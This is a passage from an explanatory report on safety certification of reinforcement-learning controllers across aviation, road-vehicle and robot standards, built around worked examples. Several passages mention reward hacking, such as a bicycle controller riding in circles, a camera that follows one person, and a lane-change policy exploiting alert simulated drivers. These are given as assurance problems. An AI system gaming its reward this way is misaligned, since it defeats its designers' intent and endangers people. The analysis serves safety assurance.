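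These analyses rarely consider a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning. Agogino and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, Goodloe describes it as learning during operation, and Wilkinson and colleagues studied a controller that learns in service. A manufacturer with a frozen policy therefore has to adapt advice meant either for supervised networks or for controllers that keep learning in service.

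### Meeting the intent by another route

There is a reply to all of this: DO-178C is only one accepted means of compliance. An applicant may propose another if it achieves the same purpose, so a network that makes MC/DC meaningless doesn't have to fail certification on that account. The FAA and NASA have supported a framework for such proposals, called the overarching properties, which Holloway (2019) set out in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. It replaces the long list of objectives with three properties that a product must have:

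- **Intent:** the written description of the product's behaviour is a correct and complete record of what the stakeholders need, including the needs that come from the safety assessment and from regulations.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as described under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

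The applicant chooses the evidence and argues for each property. For the elevator network, a mathematical bound on how fast the command can change might provide some of the assurance that structural coverage provides for ordinary code. The rigour must still match the assurance level, and the safety assessment must cover the whole product.

This makes the route more flexible but not easier. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, describe the properties as a new way to express established principles. AVSI had already warned that it would be no easier to argue that a learned system has them. The applicant also bears the risk that the regulator will reject the argument.

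The case studies support the warning. Daw and Holloway report on a neural network that monitors the backup battery of a flight recorder. Its developers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Luettig and colleagues applied the framework to their lamp detector but could not be sure that they had listed all the relevant operating conditions or thought of every source of unintended behaviour. They also had no measure of whether the tests were sufficient.

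Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, applied the framework at the highest design assurance level to a hypothetical system that keeps an airliner on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system uses three cameras and three networks that estimate the aircraft's position. Innocuity was the hardest property to establish, because nobody can identify the unneeded parts of a network. The team instead listed the ways the network could contribute to a hazard and wrote a requirement against each, but conceded that it is hard to prove such a list complete. A network can also be wrong about an ordinary image it has never seen, and it cannot detect the error itself. The flight management system must therefore announce a failure if the three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

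That solution does not transfer directly to the elevator policy. An aircraft has only one true position on the runway, so if three estimates disagree, at least one must be wrong. But sound elevator policies may choose different commands in the same gust. Flawed policies may also agree because they learned from the same faulty simulator. A useful check would have to test whether the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state, such as its angle-of-attack limit. Engineers could write that check by hand and develop it under DO-178C as usual.

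## What do aviation authorities ask of learned controllers?

A manufacturer that proposes its own means of compliance needs to know what evidence the regulator will accept. EASA is trying to specify this evidence in advance, most fully so far in a 283-page concept paper on machine learning. The FAA mostly decides what to accept project by project. Both have concentrated on supervised learning, and EASA first proposed guidance covering reinforcement learning in June 2026.

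### Authority and harm

EASA grades a learned system by assurance level, which reflects the harm a failure could cause, and by AI level, which reflects how the system and its user share authority. EASA (2026) listed four AI levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Matching version of the elevator network |
|---|---|---|
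| 0 | The system processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None |
| 1 | The system informs or suggests, and the user decides and acts | Suggested pitch on a cockpit display |
| 2 | The system can act by itself, and the user oversees it and can override it | Network moves the elevator, and the pilot can switch it off |
| 3 | The system acts with little or no human intervention | Network moves the elevator, and nothing can overrule it |

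The last row is debatable, because the pilot still chooses the pitch and the network only carries out that choice. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (2024) tells applicants to identify the user's tasks at a high level, not one control movement at a time. On that reading, the pilot remains in charge. But Level 2 also requires that the user can override the system, and nobody can override this network.

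A takeover switch would bring the network down to Level 2 but might not lower its assurance level. The pilot may have no time to use the switch just after take-off, so the function could still need DAL A.

Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. EASA will at first accept supervised models only at DAL C or below, because it has little operating experience with the guidance and lacks accepted methods for some objectives at the higher DALs. For unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is DAL D. Issue 02 excludes models that keep learning in service and all reinforcement learning.

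The elevator network with full authority would therefore fall outside the guidance because of its training method, AI level and DAL, while the advisory version falls outside only because of its training method.

EASA does not let designers reach a higher assurance level by combining lower-level parts inside an *AI/ML constituent*, its term for the learned model together with the conventional processing of its inputs and outputs. Two elevator-control networks, each at DAL C, would still count as DAL C together. The restriction does not stop designers from giving the critical part of the job to conventional equipment outside the constituent.

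EASA divides the guidance into four parts. The *trustworthiness analysis* covers the system's purpose, safety, security and ethics. *AI assurance* covers the learning process, explanations for engineers and investigators, and data recording in service. *Human factors* covers what the user needs in order to work with the system. *Safety risk mitigation* covers the risk that remains when engineers cannot understand the model's inner workings well enough. Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis, but the depth of the other parts can vary with the AI level and the assurance level. EASA applies the trustworthiness analysis to all types of learning, so the elevator team could already use it.

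### The operational design domain

As part of the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant declares the conditions in which the whole system will operate. For an airliner, these include ranges of altitude, airspeed, weight and weather. EASA also asks for the dependencies between these ranges, such as how the permitted airspeed changes with altitude. Engineers then refine these conditions into an operational design domain for the constituent. For the elevator network, they would add ranges for its seven inputs, sensor noise, control delay and gust strength.

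In supervised learning, engineers use the domain to decide which data to collect, and later which data to watch for in service. With PPO, they would use it to decide which conditions the simulator has to generate.

Engineers then need to know how much of the domain their evidence covers. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) addresses this problem, and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) addresses it for collision avoidance. Suppose the domain has eight parameters and the team divides each into ten intervals. Simulating one 20-second flight for each of the 10⁸ combinations would take about 63 years of flight time. The team could instead cover every *pair* of intervals from different parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 100 combinations, so there are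 2,800 to cover. Each flight covers 28 of them, and a few hundred well-chosen flights are enough.

Either figure depends on the width of the intervals. If a team divides the toy network's range of −10 to 10 degrees of pitch error into four equal intervals and tests the middle of each, the network gives the right command all four times. Coverage is 100%, but the tests miss the fault between 4.2 and 5.7 degrees that made the network push the nose down at 5 degrees. The same procedure with one-degree intervals would find it.

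For a controller, a team would also have to measure coverage of the states the policy visits, because the policy's own commands determine those states. The team could cover every declared weight and wind and still have almost no flights near the stall, so it would have to deliberately start some flights in the rare states.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's central idea is *learning assurance*, which extends development assurance to the learning process. It requires planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in that process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on data not used in training, and tolerate disturbances.

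Engineers usually draw development as a V. Requirements and design go down the left side, and tests come back up the right, each at the level of the requirement it checks. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the activities involved, which an applicant would carry out roughly in this order:

1. Pass requirements down from the aircraft system to the constituent, and define its operational design domain.
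2. Collect and prepare data, check their quality, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose performance measures, record the training setup, and train the model.
4. Verify the trained model on independent data, estimate how far the results extend to unseen cases, and test its response to small disturbances in the inputs.
5. Convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft, and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
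6. Integrate it into the aircraft's hardware and software, and verify the whole system against the original requirements.

The last two steps apply to the elevator policy nearly unchanged. PPO merges the second and third, leaving no data set to inspect. An inspector would instead have to examine the simulator, the range of conditions it generated and how the policy explored them.

The fourth step includes one of the most demanding objectives, a "quantifiable generalisation bound". This is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new cases than it did in the tests. For the elevator network, the team could treat a whole flight as one test case and record the share of the flight during which the pitch error exceeded 3 degrees. Let $\hat{m}$ be the average share over $N$ independent test flights, and $m$ the true average over all flights of the same kind. With probability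 at least $1-\delta$,

$$m \le \hat{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

After 10,000 flights, with $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.015. If the network spent 2% of its test time outside the tolerance, the team can be 99% confident that the true average is at most 3.5%.

That is a generalisation bound that holds however complicated the network is. It limits only an average over flights in the same simulator, so the controller could still dive on a rare flight, and the simulated aerodynamics could still be wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) raises a related objection to relying on statistics to meet EASA's objectives, which is that no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour across a large input space. This is one reason researchers have turned to mathematical proof.

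EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. Engineers and accident investigators need detail about how the model works, while a pilot needs relevant information in time to use it. A network that suggests a pitch could show the pilot a short reason beside the suggestion. If the network instead moves the elevator directly, nobody could use its fifty explanations a second, and it would be more useful to tell the pilot whether the controller is still within its domain and working normally.

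### From concept paper to rule

Most of the relevant documents are still drafts, and they treat reinforcement learning differently.

| Document | Date | Standing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published, non-binding guidance | Excluded |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed regulatory material | Left for a later extension |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft, with comments due by 12 August 2026 | Included |
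| ED-324/ARP6983, issue 1 | Target 31 December 2026 | Draft industry standard | Excluded |
| Reinforcement-learning gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | Target 30 June 2027 | Draft report | Its subject |

EASA can already refer to Issue 02 in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a particular design will deal with a certification question. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied on this basis and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025. In a proposed special condition for machine-learning systems, the UK CAA found that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes did not cover these systems adequately, and it adopted EASA's four-part framework.

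EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 is the first step towards turning the concept paper into regulation. It responds to the EU AI Act and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis for the work. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 with supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 applying the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards these domain-specific requirements. Even if EASA adopts both proposals with this scope, a controller trained by reinforcement learning will have to wait for the later extension.

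Proposed Issue 03 is the first of the concept papers to cover reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) said the draft also covers symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3 systems, whose user may be far away or absent. The wider scope removes two of the reasons that kept the full-authority elevator network out of the guidance, but it does not give permission to fly one. EASA called the draft a "vector of exploration" in its announcement and was still describing it as a proposed issue in September.

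### The joint industry standard

EASA expects applicants to rely on an industry standard for much of the detail, as they rely on DO-178C for ordinary software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one since 2019, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard uses the W-shaped process and a machine-learning constituent similar to EASA's. System engineers keep their existing standards outside the constituent and hand over to the new process inside it.

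In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE limited the first issue of their standard to frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to DAL C. An applicant can't use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for a level above C. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

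The same page lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027, which will identify the gaps in ED-324/ARP6983 for such systems. Usable guidance will probably take longer, because the report will only cover what the standard lacks. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard.

A team might try to get round the exclusion by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the elevator policy. The first network's commands would serve as the labels, so the copy might fit the wording of the standard. But agreement with those labels would show only that the copy was faithful, and a faithful copy would repeat any fault in the original policy, such as diving in a certain gust.

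According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support its own rulemaking, and the FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process and gives too little attention to testing the finished model. The FAA's objection matters especially for reinforcement learning, because a faultless training process can still produce a dangerous policy.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

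The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles rather than detailed objectives. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the agency wants to use existing processes unless they are clearly insufficient, start with functions whose failure does little harm, and move on to others as experience grows. It also separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which adapts in service. It will begin with the learned kind, which includes the elevator network.

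An applicant with an unusual design negotiates an *issue paper* with the FAA, which records the problem and the agreed way of showing compliance. Collins Aerospace did this for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in which it replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network. The company chose this function as a test case because its failure would have only minor effects, which made it DAL D. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper.

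The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process. It helps the elevator team less. Engineers can compare the network in this case with the old algorithm, which can presumably supply a correct altitude for any input, but they have no such reference for the best elevator angle in a gust.

The FAA's more general expectations have the same bias. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

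- **Precision:** how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside.
- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of the error in use.
- **Confidence:** a statistical measure of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

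Sensitivity applies readily to the elevator network, since engineers can calculate how much its command changes when a sensor reading shifts by a tenth of a degree. Precision and expected error have no direct meaning without expected outputs to compare against. The team could redefine them for whole flights, for example as the deviation from the commanded pitch, but would have to persuade the FAA that this is an adequate substitute.

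*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, expresses less confidence in existing processes. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research on how to monitor systems while they operate.

The US armed services approve their own aircraft, and their system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, lets officials formally accept a remaining risk, with more serious risks going to more senior officials. For software, the standard sets the rigor of the work according to the severity of a possible accident and the degree of control the software has. It requires the most rigorous work where software could cause a catastrophe and nobody could intervene in time. A service can therefore decide to fly an experimental learned controller before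 any general guidance exists. That decision shows that an official judged the risk worth taking, but it does not show that the controller meets a civil safety target.

### A proposal for reinforcement learning

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), of Delft University of Technology, drafted their own requirements for reinforcement learning in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*. They classify systems by how much harm they could do and how much authority they have, from Level A for catastrophic consequences to Level D for minor ones. An applicant has to meet the requirements for its system's level and all lower levels, and takes the higher level when in doubt. The table compares Levels A and D for a neural-network policy.

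| Subject | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Examples of success in expected operations | Use only in combinations of state and action already tested |
| Training environment | A declaration that it fairly represents real operation | A safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, covering all possible ranges of uncertainty and disturbance |
| Machine being controlled | A declaration that the one used in training is a fair representation | Training with real data from that machine, and safeguards that limit the policy if the machine performs unexpectedly |
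| Actions | No forbidden actions in the most common states | Analysis of actions and their sequences, with safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | A declaration of robustness after a fair number of tests | Tests across all operations and worst cases, with safeguards that anticipate hazards and untested states |
| Updates | A declaration that existing functions still work | New certification after any change |

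Several of these requirements deal with problems that guidance for supervised learning does not cover. For instance, a policy trained with a fast actuator may respond badly when the actuator wears and slows down. The Level A safeguard for the machine being controlled would address that case. From Level B upwards, the proposal also forbids a policy from passing through a "bad" state to reach a better one, which reinforcement learning will readily do if the total reward is higher.

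The full-authority elevator network would be at Level A, where the first requirement is hard to apply literally. The network's inputs are continuous, so in flight it will almost never receive exactly the same seven numbers as in a test. A workable version would have to allow use near tested states and specify how near. Ribeiro and colleagues also do not say how an applicant should measure the simulator's fidelity or how much counts as "a high level of fidelity".

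The proposal has no requirements specifically for the reward, which is its most surprising omission. The bicycle controller that rode in circles could have met the requirements for the simulator, the machine and forbidden actions. Ribeiro and colleagues present their framework as a starting point and have not yet tried it on a nearly finished application.

### Standards first or applications first?

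Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first". Writing standards first can save teams from repeating work. A team that learns only after training that it needed to record its simulator settings or reserve independent test conditions may have to start again. Common objectives also make it harder for a persuasive applicant to obtain approval with weaker evidence than others provide. EASA has less choice than the FAA because the AI Act obliges it to produce rules.

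However, people who write standards before anyone has built the systems have to guess which objectives engineers can meet. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of the objectives in Issue 02. The delays to ED-324/ARP6983 are another drawback, and they affect reinforcement learning more than supervised learning because the committee has put off reinforcement learning to a later issue.

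Regulators gain experience sooner by working from applications, but only with the applications they receive. Assessing a DAL D altitude adviser teaches them little about DAL A flight control. An agreement with one regulator may not satisfy the other, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could make learned systems too expensive to develop. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider recognition of each other's findings by the regulators.

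The choice currently makes little difference for the full-authority elevator network, because neither authority has an established route for approving it. It matters more for the advisory version, which a manufacturer could propose to the FAA now at DAL D. The manufacturer and the FAA would have to agree on what replaces labelled answers, how to judge the simulator and who reviews the reward. The European committee could use their answers in its unfinished gap analysis. A mistake in those answers would put a poor suggestion on a display rather than move the elevator directly.

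## What do the rules for road vehicles and robots ask?

Aviation's published guidance still excludes reinforcement learning. The main standards for cars and robots mostly allow it but contain little guidance on how to use it. A carmaker has to argue that the whole vehicle, including its learned parts, is acceptably safe. Robot makers usually avoid the problem by using conventional equipment for the safety functions, which can stop the machine whatever the learned policy does. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but not for a robot that falls over when its motors lose power.

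### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262, the standard that assigns ASILs, deals with malfunctions, meaning behaviour that departs from the design. A malfunction may result from a cracked solder joint in the steering computer or a sign error in the code.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any malfunction. Every part works as designed, but the function isn't good enough for the situation, or the specification is incomplete. A typical case is a camera dazzled by low sun. Engineers call the situation that exposes the weakness a triggering condition. They reduce the risk from known triggering conditions and search for others by analysis and testing.

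In December 2024, ISO published a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. UL Solutions, a safety-certification company, describes it as an extension of the other two to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and lists three sources of unsafe behaviour in an AI element. The table illustrates these sources for a learned policy that changes lanes.

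| Source of the hazard | Example | Older standard that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware error | A stray particle flips a bit in a stored parameter | ISO 26262 |
| Systematic error | A conversion tool corrupts the parameters on their way to the car's computer | ISO 26262 |
| Output insufficiency | The policy pulls out in front of a driver who can't brake in time | ISO 21448 |

Most failures specific to a learned policy belong in the last row. Carmakers already know how to protect memory and check a file transfer. Once they have done both, the remaining danger is a network that correctly computes a bad command. ISO 26262 barely covers this case because it relies on comparing behaviour with a design, and nobody designed the individual commands.

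The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 isn't always clear. The bicycle controller rode in circles because its designers had left a penalty out of the reward. That omission could count as a systematic error in development or as an insufficiency of the finished function. The label matters less than making someone responsible for reviewing the reward. If a different team handles each standard, each may assume that the other has done the review.

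ISO/PAS 8800 describes safety properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO's summary, does not cover particular methods in detail. A reinforcement-learning team therefore has to decide for itself how to show that a reward formula is sound or that a simulator is accurate enough.

### A lane change that goes as trained

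Suppose a manufacturer trains the lane-change policy in a motorway simulator. The policy earns points for progress and loses many for a collision. Whenever the car starts to pull out, the simulated driver behind reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

The car is following a lorry at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), and another car is coming up in the next lane at 35 metres a second. The closing speed $v$ is 10 metres a second. If the driver behind takes a time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a rate $b$, the gap shrinks by

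$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

before the two speeds match. In the simulator this comes to 5 + 10 = 15 metres. The policy learns that it can safely pull out into a gap of 20 metres, and that waiting for a longer one costs points.

On a real road, the driver behind glances at a navigation screen and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The gap now has to be at least 25 metres, but the policy pulls out at 20. When the driver starts to brake, the gap is down to 5 metres and still closing at 10 metres a second. Braking at the same rate as in the simulator, the driver hits the car at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. To avoid the collision, the driver would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which few cars can manage even on a dry road.

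The radar measured the gap correctly, the network gave the same command it would have given in training, and the steering carried it out. Investigators applying ISO 26262 would find no malfunction. The event is not necessarily rare, either. If one driver in a hundred reacts this slowly and the car takes such a gap five times an hour, it will happen about once in every twenty hours of driving, and the ASIL D failure-rate target does not apply to it.

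Under ISO 21448, the inattentive driver is a triggering condition and the policy's choice of gap is the insufficiency. One remedy is to retrain the policy with simulated drivers who take up to 2.5 seconds to react and would need a gap of 35 metres, but the team would then have to repeat all its tests. Another is to leave the policy unchanged and add a hand-written rule that blocks any lane change into a gap shorter than 30 metres, the distance the formula gives for a two-second reaction. A reviewer can check that rule in a minute, but in dense traffic it may leave the car stuck behind the lorry.

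The problem is harder to discover than to fix. The policy would pass every test in its own simulator, because the simulated drivers are as alert in testing as in training. Reinforcement learning also makes this kind of error more likely than imitation would. A network trained to copy recorded human drivers would tend to leave the gaps that humans leave, whereas one trained to maximise reward will exploit any unrealistic willingness of the simulated drivers to make room.

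### Safety cases for automated driving

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. It specifies the subjects the argument must cover but leaves the methods to the manufacturer. An assessor checks how thorough the case is. The preface warns that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

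For the lane-change policy, the manufacturer might claim that the car never forces a following driver into emergency braking, and offer 100,000 simulated lane changes as evidence. A competent assessor would ask why the simulated drivers all react within half a second. The assessor can find this fault without interpreting the network's parameters, so the approach is well suited to learned controllers. But it depends heavily on the assessor, because a long and tidy argument can rest on an assumption that nobody questioned.

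The United Nations has taken a similar approach for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. Its vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, approved the rules on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules consist of two documents with different legal effects. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common text for countries to build into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years. The other document is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

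That UN Regulation, which is to be No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the agreement's members in a notice dated 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the draft will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the main duties under the Global Technical Regulation. A manufacturer has to:

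- run a safety management system, which is the company's own organisation for finding and controlling risks
- validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads
- write a safety case for the whole driving task
- monitor the vehicles after sale and report on their safety.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a WP.29 session in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. The manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and no fixed number of driverless kilometres is enough to show this.

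The accompanying guidance may contain the duty most relevant to a policy trained in simulation. A draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. A manufacturer that applied it to the lane-change simulator would have to compare the simulated drivers with real ones, and would readily notice the half-second reaction time. The guidance adds no obligations of its own, so its effect depends on how strictly approval authorities apply it.

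### Robots: safety outside the policy

The usual standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was published in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on standards for humanoid robots, Part 2 now incorporates an earlier specification for robots that work close to people, including its limits on force and pressure. It also replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term is better because the danger depends on how the robot is used, and an arm that moves gently is still dangerous if it holds a knife.

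Robots rely on safety functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and stops that trigger when a person comes too near. Engineers commonly design these to ISO 13849. To reach the required performance level, they consider how many independent channels the function has, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of faults the self-tests detect, and whether one cause could disable more than one channel. A gate switch on a robot cell may therefore have two contacts, each wired to its own means of cutting the motor power. These measures suit switches and processors, but they don't estimate how often a neural network will choose a bad movement.

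Robot makers therefore keep the network out of the safety function. Suppose a learned policy controls an arm that picks parts from a bin, and a light curtain surrounds the arm. When a person breaks a beam, a conventional safety controller cuts the motor power and the brakes engage. If people walk at up to 1.6 metres a second and the arm takes at most half a second to stop after detection, the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it.

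That calculation does not depend on any property of the network, as long as a separate limiter keeps the arm below the speed at which engineers measured the stopping time. The distance would be the same even if the policy were badly trained or still learning. However, the arrangement protects people only from the hazards its designers considered. A policy that has learned to empty the bin quickly may throw a part, which a light curtain will not stop, so the cell would also need a solid fence.

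The general standard, IEC 61508, has discouraged more ambitious designs. The software part of its 2010 edition grades techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL), from highly recommended to not recommended. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the guidance is against using AI above SIL 1 and neither for nor against it at SIL 1.

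The entry in the standard covers "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning the use of AI to correct faults in a running system, though many engineers read it more broadly. It also isn't a ban. A developer who uses a technique marked "not recommended" has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. The entry still has a strong effect in practice, because an assessor will want to know why a conventional design would not do.

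### When cutting the power is dangerous

The standard way to make a robot safe is to remove its power. A robot arm's brakes then hold it still, but a two-legged robot falls because it has to keep making small corrections to stand.

To see how hard, treat a robot 1.6 metres tall as a rigid, uniform pole that pivots at its feet. If it is leaning by 5 degrees when the power goes, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later. The top of the pole lands at a speed of

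$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.6} \approx 6.9 \text{ metres a second,}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ the height. That is about 25 km/h. A real robot's knees would probably fold, which might soften the impact but would also make the direction of the fall harder to predict. If the robot weighs 70 kilograms and someone walks up to within a metre of it, an ordinary protective stop could drop it on the very person who triggered the stop.

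The alternatives all have drawbacks. If the joints lock in mid-stride, the robot falls over. The robot could stay powered and stand still, but its balance controller would have to keep working. It could kneel before the power goes off, but the controller would still have to work for another second or two, possibly just after something has gone wrong.

With either powered option, the balance controller becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a learned policy, the policy needs a performance level, and ISO 13849 provides no way to establish one for its decisions. A separate conventional controller could take over, but it would have to recover from whatever posture the policy had left the robot in. The manufacturer could also keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them, but that defeats the purpose of a robot meant to work beside them.

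Existing robot standards do not cover these machines. BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps in its notice for a new project: ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for personal-care robots does not apply in industry.

The new standard will be ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged and four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. The standard will apply in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also won't cover a robot whose speed and direction an operator controls throughout.

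In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into workplaces. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, a manufacturer has to define its own safe state for a falling robot and defend the choice.

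### Grading AI by technology and use

ISO and IEC have a broader scheme for deciding when a safety function may contain AI. It grades each application by how it uses the AI and by how well existing methods can assure the technology. They published the scheme in 2024 in TR 5469, a technical report that sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report in full as an Indian standard.

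| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make automatic decisions | A learned policy lowers a humanoid to the floor when someone comes too close |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network warns technicians of brake wear |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make automatic decisions | A training program finds gains for a conventional balance controller |
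| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot make automatic decisions | A program sets the thresholds for a maintenance display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A picking policy keeps running into the speed limiter |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A picking policy runs on a separate computer, with its behaviour confined |

The difference between Levels C and D matters when safety is kept outside the policy, as it usually is. Suppose the speed limiter fails to respond once in every thousand demands. If the policy triggers it once a day, the arm will exceed the limit about once in three years. If the policy triggers it every hour, around the clock, that will happen about every six weeks. A policy with no access to the limiter can therefore still make the cell less safe by triggering it more often. A team that claims Level D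 would have to show that the policy does not rely on its protection in this way. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a system to keep learning in service.

The other half of the scheme has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and engineers can identify ones that are sufficient. For Class III, nobody knows a suitable set of methods, and the scheme provides a way to use the technology only at level D. A component can contain technology from more than one class. The software libraries that execute a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

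A frozen policy could fall into Class II or Class III. A small network with seven inputs might reach Class II if engineers can prove limits on its behaviour, while a large one that steers from camera images might stay in Class III. Because the class depends on the available evidence rather than the training method, a team can't use the scheme to determine in advance whether its policy will qualify. The scheme does require the team to name the extra methods it relies on, so an assessor can challenge them.

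TR 5469 is also unusual in discussing two problems specific to reinforcement learning. One is reward hacking. In the report's example, a surveillance camera rewarded for detecting people learns to follow whoever it has found, and misses events elsewhere. The report suggests using an independent system to check the reward claims, or a separate reward function based only on the desired outcome. These measures could have caught the problem with the circling bicycle. They would not have helped the lane-change policy, because its reward was reasonable and the problem was in how the drivers were simulated.

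The other problem is safe exploration. A machine that learns by trial and error has to avoid dangerous actions during training, but avoiding them limits what it can learn about danger. Training in a simulator removes the immediate hazard but introduces the simulation gap.

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The part with examples of application, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

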